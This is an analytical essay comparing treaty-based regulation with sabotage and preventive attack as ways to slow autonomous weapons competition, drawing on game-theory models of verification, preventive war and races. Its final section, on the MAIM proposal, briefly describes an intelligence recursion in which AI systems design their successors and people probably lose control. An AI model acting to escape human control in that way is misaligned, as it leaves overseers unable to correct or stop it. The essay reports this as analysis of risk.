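# Regulating or Spoiling a Military AI Race: Arms Control and Unilateral Interference in Autonomous Weapons Competition

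## What it means to regulate or to spoil an autonomous weapons race

Once a person activates it, an autonomous weapon selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Several states are developing such weapons, and many researchers worry that each state's progress will push the others to move faster and with less care. A state that wants to slow this competition has two broad strategies. It can regulate, which means settling on limits that its rivals also accept, whether by treaty, political declaration or each side holding back for as long as the other does. Or it can spoil, which means interfering with a rival's programme without the rival's consent, by anything from withholding parts to bombing a factory. Nobody has fully carried out either strategy against a military AI programme, so the evidence is indirect and comes from formal models, the history of other weapons, partial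 attempts in current conflicts, surveys and war games.

### Levels of autonomy

The definition of an autonomous weapon comes from Pentagon Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. Altmann and Sauer (2017) based their analysis of the arms-race problem on it in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*. The definition depends on who chooses and attacks the target. A drone that takes off, navigates and lands by itself is not an autonomous weapon if a person chooses all its targets.

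Specialists usually sort weapons by what the human does during an attack:

- In the loop, a person approves each attack. Most drones in Ukraine worked this way in October 2025, when Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the US policy, described them to the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez as mostly remotely controlled.
- On the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person supervises and can stop it. The air and missile defences of a US Navy warship have a mode like this. The crew switches it on when incoming missiles leave no time to approve each shot, and the machine then detects the threats and fires.
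- Out of the loop, nobody approves or supervises the individual attack. Israel's Harpy, a munition that circles over an area looking for radar signals and dives on the source, can operate this way.

Weapons at the second and third levels both count as autonomous, since neither needs human input after activation. The levels describe how a machine is used more than the machine itself, and one system can often run at more than one level.

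Altmann and Sauer would call the warship's defences "automatic" instead. Such systems repeat pre-programmed actions against missiles and shells in a fairly orderly setting, whereas the weapons that worry them would roam open ground for long periods and attack vehicles, buildings or people. They admit that the boundary is blurry. A defensive system that fires back at the source of incoming fire already falls between the two categories. Any rule has to draw a line within this grey area, which is one reason why people still disagree about meaningful human control, the standard that a person must understand, direct and be able to limit a weapon's use of force.

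### Why speed pushes the human out

The pressure to build these weapons comes from the security dilemma. Robert Jervis wrote in 1978 that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. They respond, and the first state may end up no better off. Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, cites Charles Glaser's qualification that making a rival less secure is not obviously bad for the state that does it, and may even deter an attack. The damage comes from the rival's reaction, or from a new weapon that makes war worse for everyone. Scharre's example is poison gas in the First World War, which Germany pursued partly out of fear of French work on it. Soldiers on both sides suffered more, and neither army gained much.

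With autonomous weapons, the dilemma comes mainly from their speed. A remotely controlled drone has to send information to its operator, wait for a decision and receive the command. Altmann and Sauer put the link delay at up to a few seconds and note that human deliberation can take minutes. A weapon that avoids both delays can act first. It also has no radio link for an enemy to jam, hijack or use to find it. So a government that prefers to keep people in control has to consider what happens if its enemy does not. Bob Work, then US deputy defence secretary, said in 2016 that the United States would not delegate lethal decisions to machines except where events outran human reactions, but conceded that it might face a competitor "more willing to delegate authority to machines than we are".

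Payne (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, reaches the same conclusion and extends it to supervision, arguing that the security dilemma and the tactical advantages of speed make it hard to keep a human in the loop, or even on it. Supervisors can't usefully stop the action if it moves too fast for them to follow.

Scharre calls the result an "arms race in speed", borrowing from biologists' accounts of predators and prey that evolve against each other with no relative gain. The nearest civilian case is high-frequency trading, where algorithms that react in milliseconds have contributed to sudden market crashes. Financial regulators can impose circuit breakers that halt trading, but states have no regulator above them and would have to create any equivalent themselves.

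Altmann and Sauer distinguish two dangers. Arms-race instability is the tendency of one side's deployment to provoke a larger one by the other. Crisis instability is the incentive to strike early, or the chance of striking by mistake, once a confrontation has begun. They imagine two swarms of armed drones close to each other in a political crisis. One swarm's software misclassifies a glint of sunlight as a rocket flame and has a fraction of a second to respond. During the Cold War, both superpowers received false warnings of nuclear attack, but people had time to catch the errors because missiles took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive and bombers took hours. Combat at machine speed would remove that time. This is an argument from analogy, since no one has watched two autonomous swarms meet in a crisis. Altmann and Sauer also acknowledge that the mechanism does not operate where only one side has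 such weapons.

Commanders also have reason to limit autonomy, because they fear that autonomous weapons could kill their own troops faster than anyone could intervene. US air defence batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre told Rodriguez that senior American officers generally want humans to stay in control, but that he expects machines to take over the wider battlefield over decades. He thinks the outcome will depend more on what works in war than on what officers prefer beforehand.

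States fear falling behind because small differences in the quality of military AI could decide battles, and because a government cannot judge a rival's algorithms as easily as it can count its tanks. Payne also expected rapid gains that only some states could match, and drew a parallel with the early nuclear era. States that have the technology might blackmail others, and states that fear what a rival would do with it might launch preventive strikes, using force now to stop the rival from becoming stronger later. Payne mentions this only in passing and does not estimate how likely it is. But the fear of a stronger rival is the basic motive for spoiling, and it comes from the same dilemma that gives states a reason to regulate.

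### Whether this is an arms race

Scharre thinks "arms race" is the wrong name for military competition in AI. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which reserves the term for comparable rivals whose military spending grows abnormally fast because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at above 10 per cent, sometimes reaching 20 or 25. The United States and China arguably qualify as comparable rivals, but in 2021 military AI spending was too low to fit the term. An outside estimate put US military research spending on AI at $5 billion in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. Scharre made the same argument to Rodriguez in October 2025, putting the share at roughly 1 per cent and saying, "That's not even a priority."

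He sees a competition in adoption. American and Chinese forces can draw on AI of roughly the same quality, and a gap of six to twelve months between the leading laboratories matters little if the US military is five or ten years behind them in using their AI. Horowitz (2018) had made the historical case for this view in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, arguing that AI resembles electricity or the combustion engine more than a missile, and that the advantage from such technologies goes to whoever organises around them best. The British navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but planned to use its planes as spotters for battleships, while the American and Japanese navies used carriers as mobile airfields and changed naval war.

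By contrast, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth said military AI "is going to be a race" in which "speed wins", in a statement quoted by Lawfare, a publication on national security law.

Figures for total military spending still partly support Scharre. *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025* (Guiberteau Ricard and colleagues, 2026), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports that world spending rose 2.9 per cent in real terms in 2025, to $2,887 billion. Outside the United States, it rose 9.2 per cent. SIPRI estimates that China's spending grew 7.4 per cent and Russia's 5.9 per cent, both fast but below Wallace's threshold, while American spending fell 7.5 per cent.

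For 2027, the Pentagon requested $54.6 billion for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which had received $225.9 million in 2026, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026). That is about 240 times as much. The total US defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 per cent above the current year's budget, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026).

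Congress still has to approve the request, however. Only $1 billion of the group's money was in the regular budget. The other $53.6 billion depended on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that the Senate can pass by simple majority. In November the chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said that a $350 billion reconciliation bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). Senators have tried to rescue part of the wider package with a bill that moves nearly $69 billion of the requested one-time money into regular funding and includes drones among its priorities, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*. *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, has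 suggested giving up some costly traditional weapons to pay for cheap autonomous ones if the rest of the money doesn't come through.

Most of the money would not buy autonomy as such, either. *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) lists $16.9 billion that would go to buying unmanned systems, $14.4 billion to defences against them, $13.5 billion to logistics and $4.5 billion to collaborative autonomy, the software that lets machines work together.

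Scharre's remark about priorities is now out of date, but his description has held up better. One country's budget request does not meet a definition that requires two rivals to spend abnormally at once, and the SIPRI estimate for China covers its whole military, not just autonomous weapons. But the United States is visibly competing to adopt these weapons. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026, and Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that it is to begin operating by October 2027. Its founders' first tasks include creating career fields for robotics and asking Congress for the power to buy equipment. Horowitz and Scharre expected organisational problems like these to matter most.

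Whether the competition is called an arms race matters for policy. Rivals in a spending race could cap the number of weapons each side holds, as the superpowers did with missiles, but a contest over doctrine and training has no obvious number to cap. Scharre concedes that believing in a race can do harm even if there isn't one, because militaries are tempted to skip tests. In a non-AI example, developers of the V-22 Osprey, a tiltrotor aircraft, were under schedule pressure and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of one aerodynamic hazard, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. In October 2026 Hegseth asked a panel of officials to tell him "which rules can be signed away".

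### The range of options

Regulating and spoiling each include several measures, and together these range from statements of principle to air strikes. Different measures affect different stages of a weapon's life: research, production in quantity, fielding (getting tested weapons to trained units) and performance in combat. No one has measured these effects for autonomous weapons, so the likely effects below are inferences from how each measure works.

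| Measure | What states do | What it would mainly slow |
|---|---|---|
| Political declaration | Announce shared principles without legal force | Fielding, if governments test and review more than they would have anyway |
| Limits on use | Accept rules on targets, places or human supervision | Performance in combat, since waiting for a person costs time |
| Ban | Give up fielding and using autonomous weapons | Fielding, and production as buyers disappear |
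| Supply denial | Withhold components, tools or computing hardware from a rival | Production, and any research that needs scarce hardware |
| Covert sabotage | Damage a rival's programme secretly and not admit it | Research or production, and sometimes performance in combat |
| Open attack | Destroy facilities or stocks by force | Production and fielding |

The first three measures require the consent of the states they restrict, unlike the last three. States can combine the two kinds. For example, a government may deny a rival parts while negotiating with it. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, uses the threat of spoiling to produce restraint.

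Altmann and Sauer compare the main forms of regulation and favor a ban. They dismiss a moratorium as too easy to break, because civilian research would keep improving the same technology. A voluntary code of conduct would address some legal worries but not the dangers of speed. A narrower deal among the leading powers could keep swarms apart and prohibit targeting nuclear weapons. This would directly address the risk of escalation, but they doubt that any capable state would accept the loss of military power. That objection is strange coming from supporters of a ban, which would require the same states to give up more. They answer that a ban would also address the ethical and legal problems, and so might attract enough political will to overcome the difficulty of verifying it. Scharre considers a total ban unrealistic given the military incentives.

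A ban, as they use the term, would forbid a practice but not the technology behind it. They cite as a precedent the 1995 prohibition on blinding laser weapons, which was added to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. That prohibition permits every use of lasers except to blind soldiers. Research would therefore continue under a ban, and a state that later abandoned the ban would not have to develop the technology from scratch.

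How much spoiling could achieve depends on how hard autonomous weapons are to make, and Payne disagrees with Altmann and Sauer about this. Altmann and Sauer think they are easy to make compared with nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons require no ore or centrifuges, useful sensors have fallen in price from five figures to a few hundred dollars, and anyone who obtains the software can copy it. That leaves few choke points for a state to target. Payne expected serious technical barriers and shortages of expertise, which would give an outside power more opportunities to interfere. Horowitz treats the question as open, arguing that military AI close to commercial products should spread quickly but that AI dependent on specialised defence research or very expensive computing should not.

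Both sides may be right about different weapons. A crude drone that fires at a simple visual pattern was already feasible in 2017, so keeping it from a rival looks nearly impossible. A large coordinated swarm is harder to build and probably easier to hold back. Even then, the delay between research and deployment limits what the attacker gains. If a rival's forces are five years behind its own laboratories, losing a year of research may not change the weapons its soldiers use.

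### How to judge the two strategies

Three questions apply to every measure in the range: how much delay it buys, how the rival responds, and what side effects follow.

Delay is the time between when a rival would otherwise have fielded a capability and when it actually does. Destroyed equipment and signed treaties don't measure this. Because nobody can observe when the rival would otherwise have fielded the capability, estimates of delay always rest partly on guesses about its plans, and those who carried out an operation or negotiated an agreement have reasons to overestimate the delay.

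The rival can comply with an agreement, cheat on it, or comply while preparing a breakout, a rapid move to the banned capability before others can react. After sabotage or attack, it might give up, or it might spend more, hide its work, find new suppliers or retaliate. The security dilemma gives some reason to expect the latter reactions, and a large enough reaction would leave the rival further ahead than if no one had interfered.

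Side effects are whatever the measure does besides slowing the weapon. Open attack can start a war. Inspectors checking compliance with a ban may learn things that would help their own side attack. Controls on components can hold back civilian robotics and AI, which is why Altmann and Sauer wanted to restrict a use of the technology rather than the technology itself. A government trying to make up for lost time may deploy replacement weapons with less testing than the originals would have had.

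## What formal models say about restraint and interference

Formal models can show what conditions treaties and sabotage each need to work, which makes it easier to ask whether autonomous weapons meet them. The models cannot measure how much delay either would cause, because nobody knows the real payoffs.

### Restraint as a repeated game

The usual starting point is the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two states each choose whether to hold back or race. In an illustrative version, each state gets 3 per period if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races while its rival holds back gets 5 and leaves the rival with 0. Racing has the higher payoff whatever the rival does, so two states that play only once will both race and get 1 each, although they could have had 3 each by holding back.

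States that face each other repeatedly have more to lose by cheating. Suppose two states agree to hold back, but one races in secret. The other discovers this after T periods, and from then on both race. The cheating state gets 5 in each of the first T periods and 1 in every later period. If both had kept the agreement, each would get 3 in every period. Comparing these payoffs requires a discount factor, d, the value today of a payoff of 1 next period. With d = 0.9, a payoff of 10 next period is worth 9 now.

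Keeping the agreement is then worth 3/(1 − d) in total, and cheating is worth (5 − 4d^T)/(1 − d). Restraint holds if keeping the agreement is worth at least as much as cheating, which simplifies to d^T ≥ 1/2. With d = 0.9, the rival must discover the cheating within 6 periods. Keeping the agreement is worth 30, while cheating is worth 28.7 if the rival discovers it after 6 periods and 30.9 if after 7. A government that cares less about the future needs much closer watching. With d = 0.7, the rival must discover the cheating within one period.

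Suppose the victim answers cheating with sabotage as well as racing, and this cuts the cheat's later payoff from 1 to 0. The condition loosens to d^T ≥ 2/5, and the limit rises from 6 periods to 8. The threat of spoiling, similar to the one MAIM relies on, can therefore support regulation by giving each side more time to catch the other.

But the threat has to be credible. By the time the victim discovers the cheating, the agreement has already failed, and sabotage would cost money and might bring retaliation. If the victim would do better by racing without sabotage, the cheat can ignore the threat, and the limit goes back to 6.

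The sabotage also has to depend on cheating. Suppose a state sabotages its rival throughout the agreement as a precaution, lowering the rival's payoff by 1 per period whether or not it complies. Complying then yields 2 per period, while cheating yields 4 until discovery and 0 afterwards. The condition is again d^T ≥ 1/2, so the extra time allowed for discovery is lost, and the rival is worse off even when it complies.

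These results depend on cheating being unmistakable once discovered and on both sides then racing forever. Real evidence of cheating is often ambiguous, and two states stuck in a costly race would be tempted to negotiate again, which weakens the threat as a deterrent. Meeting the condition doesn't guarantee restraint either, because racing is still each state's best response if it expects the other to race.

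For autonomous weapons, the hardest requirement to meet is probably quick discovery, because a software update could let a remotely controlled drone choose its own targets without changing how it looks.

### Why inspection can fail when both sides want limits

Inspections are the obvious way to discover cheating sooner, but states often refuse them even when an agreement would leave both sides better off. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) attribute this to a transparency-security trade-off, in which inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal what an enemy needs in order to attack.

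In one model, one state decides whether to arm and another watches it. The arming state can pay for a secret build-up that may succeed in any given period. The watching state may notice, and is more likely to if the arming state admits inspectors. But inspectors can find targets, recruit spies and learn about military weaknesses, so admitting them improves the watching state's prospects in a war or an arms race.

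An agreement therefore has to satisfy both sides. Inspection must reveal enough that the arming state expects to lose more from getting caught than it would gain from a secret build-up. It must also reveal little enough that the watching state would rather keep the agreement than exploit what it has learned. Suppose, for example, that inspectors must be able to visit at least 60 per cent of the relevant sites to deter cheating, but that visits to 40 per cent would already make a surprise attack attractive. Then no level of inspection satisfies both states, and both keep arming.

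Coe and Vaynman find that the obstacle to arms control is what inspectors see beyond whether a state is arming. If inspections revealed only that, some agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. Even a state that arms more slowly than a cheating rival would lose nothing by signing, because it would see the rival's build-up at once and react just as fast as it would have without an agreement. Both sides would save the cost of arming for as long as the agreement lasted.

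The severity of the trade-off depends on what the parties want to limit and which other secrets are kept nearby. Small items that resemble civilian products and that a state can make quickly at many sites require more intrusive inspection. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into bombs. Inspectors could check the first ban at a few large plants, but checking the second might take them to many military bases, where bomb-making would be easy to disguise as testing of ordinary explosives.

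Autonomous weapons look more like the harder case. A banned weapon may have the same hardware as a permitted drone, and a state could load the forbidden software at almost any base. To check for it, inspectors might need to examine the targeting code of weapons the state is allowed to keep, and that code could show an enemy how to deceive those weapons. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) points out that limits on such technology must also spare its civilian uses.

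The model suggests that a partial limit may be easier to check than a ban. Coe and Vaynman reason that a technically capable state limited to a hundred nuclear weapons needs less watching than one limited to zero, because a few hidden weapons would change the balance less. A cap on the size of drone swarms might have the same advantage, but only if small violations bring small gains, which would not be true if one update could convert a whole fleet.

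The theory has some historical support. Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in disputes over Iraq's weapons, in great-power competition between the world wars, and in the Cold War. These rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. But none of them involved weapons that states could change through software alone, so the application to autonomous weapons is an inference from the theory.

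### How the time to respond can shrink

In the simple repeated game, the acceptable detection time stays the same. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) shows how it could shrink while both sides comply. The paper models a pause in advanced AI development between a leading country and a follower six months behind. Both stop improving their systems but keep installing computer chips, and their computing power doubles every six months. The later in the pause a country starts to cheat, the faster it can therefore advance.

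In Gan's main example, a follower that cheats at the start needs 12 months to overtake the paused leader. If it complies for a year before cheating, it needs 8.6 months, and if it complies for two years, 5.7 months. The gap between the two countries' systems stays the same during compliance, so nothing visible changes.

Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter cheating. The illustrative payoffs are 2.5 for cooperation, 3.2 for a secret advance that the rival doesn't answer in time, and 1 for a race in which both advance. With these numbers, a 32 per cent chance of timely detection is enough, because cheating would then yield an expected payoff of about 2.5, the same as complying. But a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 per cent of the time. A government that worries about a reckless rival might reasonably want a higher chance of detection, which would cost more.

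As the window shrinks, inspectors must work harder to keep even the 32 per cent chance. In the example, the cost of monitoring exceeds the value of the agreement after 18.9 months. Halving that cost extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start. If the leader takes two months to respond after detecting a violation, the limit falls to 10.9 months.

Close rivals have the least time before the follower catches up. If the follower has as much computing power as the leader but is six months behind, it can catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. This is in tension with the common intuition that equals find it easiest to agree.

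Monitoring deters cheating only if the leader would do better by responding than by waiting. In Gan's main example, a leader that discovers cheating gets a payoff of 1 from restarting its programme and 0.6 from waiting, so it restarts. In a much more dangerous scenario, where an immediate race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, the leader would rather fall behind than restart, and no amount of monitoring can deter the follower until about six months of safety research have made a race more survivable.

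These dates are not forecasts for a weapons treaty, because Gan chose the payoffs for illustration. Gan also counts monitoring only as a financial cost and omits the security risk that Coe and Vaynman describe. The main example treats the leader as strategically defeated if it is overtaken during the pause, although in the same simulation it can still reach the final stage of AI development first.

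The shrinking window could also apply to autonomous weapons, because civilian progress would make a breakout easier each year, much as Altmann and Sauer feared would happen under a moratorium. But an army that breaks out still has to buy the weapons, train its soldiers and work out how to use them. If that takes years, the other side has much longer to respond than it would in a contest between AI laboratories.

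### Why a state might attack before its rival grows stronger

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that two states may fight even when each knows everything about the other, including any cheating, because a state that is growing stronger cannot commit itself to being generous later.

In an illustrative case, two states dispute a territory worth 1 per period. War would settle the dispute permanently but destroy 10 per cent of the territory's value. The declining state has a 50 per cent chance of winning a war today and a 30 per cent chance from the next period on. If it fights now, it can expect 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 per period. If it waits, its rival can later demand 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, the amount the rival would expect from war, and leave the declining state with 0.37.

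Both states would prefer an even split forever to a war today. The rival might sincerely promise an even split, but the declining state knows that the rival can demand 0.63 of the territory once it is stronger. Even an offer of the whole territory for the current period may not be enough. With a discount factor of 0.9, fighting now is worth 4.5 in total to the declining state, while taking that offer and accepting 0.37 in each later period is worth 4.33, so it attacks.

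For patient states, preventive attack is rational when the shift in the chance of winning exceeds L/(1 − L), where L is the share of the value that war destroys. If war destroys 10 per cent, the shift must exceed about 11 percentage points. If it destroys 30 per cent, the threshold is about 43 points. The risk of preventive war therefore rises when changes in power are large and sudden, and falls as the expected destruction increases.

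Sabotage or a limited air strike usually involves much smaller losses than a war, so by this reasoning a smaller shift in power could justify it. But war in Powell's model ends the dispute, whereas an operation against a weapons programme only postpones the shift. Once the rival recovers, the attacker faces the same choice again, possibly against a better-protected target.

Powell's example also treats the change in power as something that happens by itself, perhaps through economic growth, while building a weapon is a choice. Here Coe and Vaynman draw on work by Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro, who found that a state that could see its rival's arming perfectly could deter it by threatening punishment and would not need to attack. Coe and Vaynman add that the rival could provide this information by admitting inspectors, unless it feared how the information would be used. Secrecy about weapons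 can therefore come from the inspecting state's commitment problem, because that state cannot promise to ignore what it learns.

Whether this applies to autonomous weapons depends on how quickly they change the balance of power. Payne expected them to change it quickly. If Horowitz and Scharre are right that organisations adopt military AI slowly, the balance will shift a little each year, leaving more time to bargain. The case for a preventive attack would then be weak for most drones, but stronger for a capability that made existing defences useless within months.

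Speed creates a related danger. Powell shows that a first-strike advantage works like a sudden shift in power, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its rival the chance to attack first. If war destroys 10 per cent of what is at stake, a settlement becomes unstable when attacking first rather than second raises the chance of winning by more than about 11 percentage points. This gives a threshold for the crisis instability that worried Altmann and Sauer. Fast swarms might create an advantage that large, but nobody has measured it.

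### Making a promise of restraint believable

A rising state could try to prevent an attack by making its promises more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers how the United States might do this if its rivals expected it to gain a decisive advantage from powerful AI. In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and its rival doesn't know which. The United States sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the United States gains the advantage and decides whether to use it to dominate the rival.

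A government cannot prove its restraint by spending a lot of money up front. An aggressive government would willingly spend as much, because it expects to profit from domination later and so has even more reason than a restrained one to avoid an attack. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate can work if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. Then even an aggressive government would keep its word, and the rival would not need to know its intentions. Patell and Guest doubt that reputational damage would be a large enough penalty, since a dominant state might no longer care what others think.

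Governments also change, and a later American one might ignore the penalty. Suppose, for illustration, that the rival would lose 10 by launching a preventive attack and 100 by being dominated. It will hold back only if it puts the chance of the penalty being ignored at 10 per cent or less. However, New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* summarises a 2026 book in which Vaynman argues that domestic uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible.

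Autonomous weapons alone are unlikely to bring the kind of dominance described in this model. There would be less to gain from breaking a promise, so a smaller penalty would be enough to deter it, and rivals would have less reason to attack. The model is most relevant where autonomous weapons form part of a wider lead in AI.

One of the paper's more speculative ideas is that a state could build "active shields", weapons systems with technical locks that allow them to fire only in response to an attack. Rivals would have to believe that the locks worked, that they covered a large enough part of the arsenal and that the state was not building unlocked replacements. The systems would also have to be hard to trigger with a faked attack. A lock that disables a weapon outside a certain area would be easier to design, because it would only need to detect the weapon's location. But a rival would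 still want to inspect it, which raises the transparency-security trade-off again.

### What one act of interference is worth

A calculation shows how sensitive the case for sabotage is to the rival's reaction. Suppose an operation has a 50 per cent chance of delaying a rival's weapon by two years, and each year of delay is worth 10 to the attacker. The expected benefit is 0.5 × 2 × 10 = 10. The operation costs 2, and there is a 30 per cent risk of retaliation that would do 20 in damage, an expected loss of 6, which leaves a net gain of 2.

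Now suppose that the rival responds by putting more money and people into the programme, and that this speeds it up by half a year whether or not the sabotage worked. This lowers the attacker's result by 5, to −3. The rival still gets its weapon half a year later, on average, than it would have without the operation, but the attacker loses more than it gains from the delay.

The operation's expected gain was already small. A rival speed-up of about ten weeks would eliminate it, as would a drop in the chance of success from 50 to 40 per cent. Secrecy helps if it prevents a reaction. If the rival speeds up only in the 30 per cent of cases in which it also retaliates, the expected loss from the speed-up is 1.5 and the operation is still worth +0.5.

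The most doubtful input is probably the value of a year's delay, which may be almost nothing if the rival's army takes years to adopt what its laboratories develop.

Gan roughly compares less violent kinds of interference. In the paper's AI model, halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a simplified stand-in for hardware restrictions, adds 1.3 months to the 12 months it needs to catch up. Halving the rate at which it learns from the leader adds 2.9 months. In this example, the leader gains more by protecting its secrets than by restricting the follower's hardware, and protecting secrets is also less provocative. Gan doesn't include the cost of these measures or any attempt by the follower to get around them.

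### Sabotage that makes a target doubt itself

Sabotage may also work by persuading a government that its own project is hopeless. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) presents a model of this possibility, inspired by Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges. In the model, one state threatens to sanction another unless it abandons a project. The first state may also secretly interfere with the project so that it looks less likely to succeed than it is. The interference is assumed to do no physical damage, which isolates the effect of doubt.

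Suppose, for illustration, that sanctions would cost the target 30 per cent of what a successful project is worth, so it gives up if it thinks the chance of success is below 30 per cent. An attack makes the chance of success look half as large as it is. The target thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that its opponent can carry out such an attack, and it knows that an opponent able to attack would do so.

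If nobody could interfere, the target would abandon projects with less than a 30 per cent chance of success. When an attacker may have interfered, tests that suggest a 20 per cent chance mean the true figure is either 20 or 40 per cent, which averages 30. The target therefore gives up whenever its tests suggest less than 20 per cent, so an attacker can make it abandon projects with a true chance of up to 40 per cent.

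But suspicion has a drawback for the state making the threat. If no attack takes place, the target now gives up only when its true chance is below 20 per cent, because it suspects the bad results are fake. A state that cannot carry out such attacks is worse off when its rival believes it might.

The advantage also shrinks as the target becomes more suspicious. If the target is 90 per cent sure that its opponent has the ability, an attack can make it abandon a project only if the project's true chance of success is about 32 per cent or less. Vićić and colleagues show that the attacker may then be worse off than if it had never had the ability. Because the target already discounts bad news, the project would look better than it is if the attacks stopped, so the attacker has to keep spending resources on them.

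Software for autonomous weapons may suit this strategy in one respect, since developers often struggle to explain why a machine-learning system failed, but the strategy depends on the target's willingness to quit. A country at war may value a working weapon so highly that even a small chance of success justifies continuing, and it can test the weapon in battle many times. In the model, the target also cannot hire better engineers or improve its security, although both are likely responses once it suspects sabotage.

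### Races in which haste causes accidents

In the models so far, the danger is mostly that one state gains an advantage over another. Other models add the risk that hurried deployment will cause a disaster for both, such as an accidental war.

Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, model two states that learn about a risky technology over time. Each can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy a limited version, or deploy the most powerful version it can build. More powerful versions are more likely to win the race but also to cause a disaster. The model also includes enmity, meaning how bad a rival's victory would be for a state.

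Greater enmity never makes the race safer, but a gap between the rivals can make it either safer or more dangerous. A state that is far behind, or that could live with losing, tends to wait. A hostile state that is only somewhat behind may cut corners because that is its best remaining chance to win. If that state catches up, the risk of disaster falls.

Sabotage that turns a close race into a modest gap could therefore create the kind of frustrated rival that takes the most risks. Pushing the rival much further behind might make it give up, but an attacker can rarely choose the size of the setback so precisely.

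Safety research can increase the risk of disaster in the same model. In one simulation with low enmity, the state that is behind holds back if deploying the most powerful version of its AI carries an 18 per cent risk of disaster. If better safety methods reduce that risk to 16 per cent, both states deploy their most powerful versions at every stage, and the overall risk rises. Large enough improvements make the race safer. For autonomous weapons, this suggests that modest gains in reliability could encourage armies to remove human supervision too early.

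Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that the prospect of a shared disaster, however terrible, would not stop states from racing. If its rival is going to deploy anyway, a state faces the same risk of disaster whether it deploys first or waits, so its decision depends only on the prize for winning. Tan contrasts this with a 2025 model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of moving first. In their model, states choose whether to start racing, whereas in Tan's they are already racing and expect each other to continue.

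Tan names autonomous weapons as a plausible example, but they fit the argument only partly. It assumes that the winner takes almost all of the prize and that a disaster hurts both sides equally. A state that fields autonomous weapons second still has an army, so it does not lose everything. Some accidents also hurt mainly the side that causes them, as when a weapon attacks its own troops, and Tan finds that caution returns when the state that deploys bears enough of the harm. That gives some hope that states will show restraint with unreliable weapons, but less hope for reliable weapons that could still start a war by accident.

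What rivals know about each other can raise or lower the risk of an accident. Stafford and colleagues assume that both sides can see each other's progress, so they don't test the effect of secrecy, but their results imply that a hostile state may become more reckless if it learns that it is slightly behind, and more careful if it learns that it has caught up. Gan notes that in 2024 Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled the effect of varying what states know about each other's capabilities, and how that effect depends on how decisive victory would be. An inspection system could therefore reassure both sides that nobody is cheating and still raise the risk of an accident, if it also showed one of them that it was losing.

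## Arguments over threatening a rival's AI programme with sabotage

In the repeated game, the threat of sabotage gave two states a little more time to catch each other cheating. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) gives the threat a much larger role. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. Their proposal, MAIM, concerns superintelligence, which they define as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

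MAIM is both a forecast and advice. The forecast is that great powers can already disable each other's AI projects and will do so rather than accept a rival's dominance. The advice is that governments should make this stand-off more stable instead of trying to escape it. Someone could believe the forecast and still think the advice is bad.

### Why a state would fear a rival's AI monopoly

Hendrycks and colleagues think a state with far better AI might invent "superweapons". Some, such as next-generation drones or a cyberweapon that destroys a country's infrastructure, would let it subdue rivals without disturbing nuclear deterrence. Others would undermine nuclear deterrence, for instance by revealing where missile submarines are. A state with these weapons would hold what Hendrycks and colleagues call a strategic monopoly, and its rivals would survive only if it let them.

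The urgency comes from a process they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation designs the next. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works at 100 times human speed. Even if research overall went only ten times faster, a decade of progress would fit into a year, and a lead of a few months could become too large to close. They also think people would probably lose control of a recursion run at full speed, which would endanger every country. A rival therefore has a reason to intervene whether it expects the project to succeed or to go wrong.

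They cite two precedents. Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American officials considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. Neither attack took place, so the cases are better evidence that people find the idea tempting than that governments act on it.

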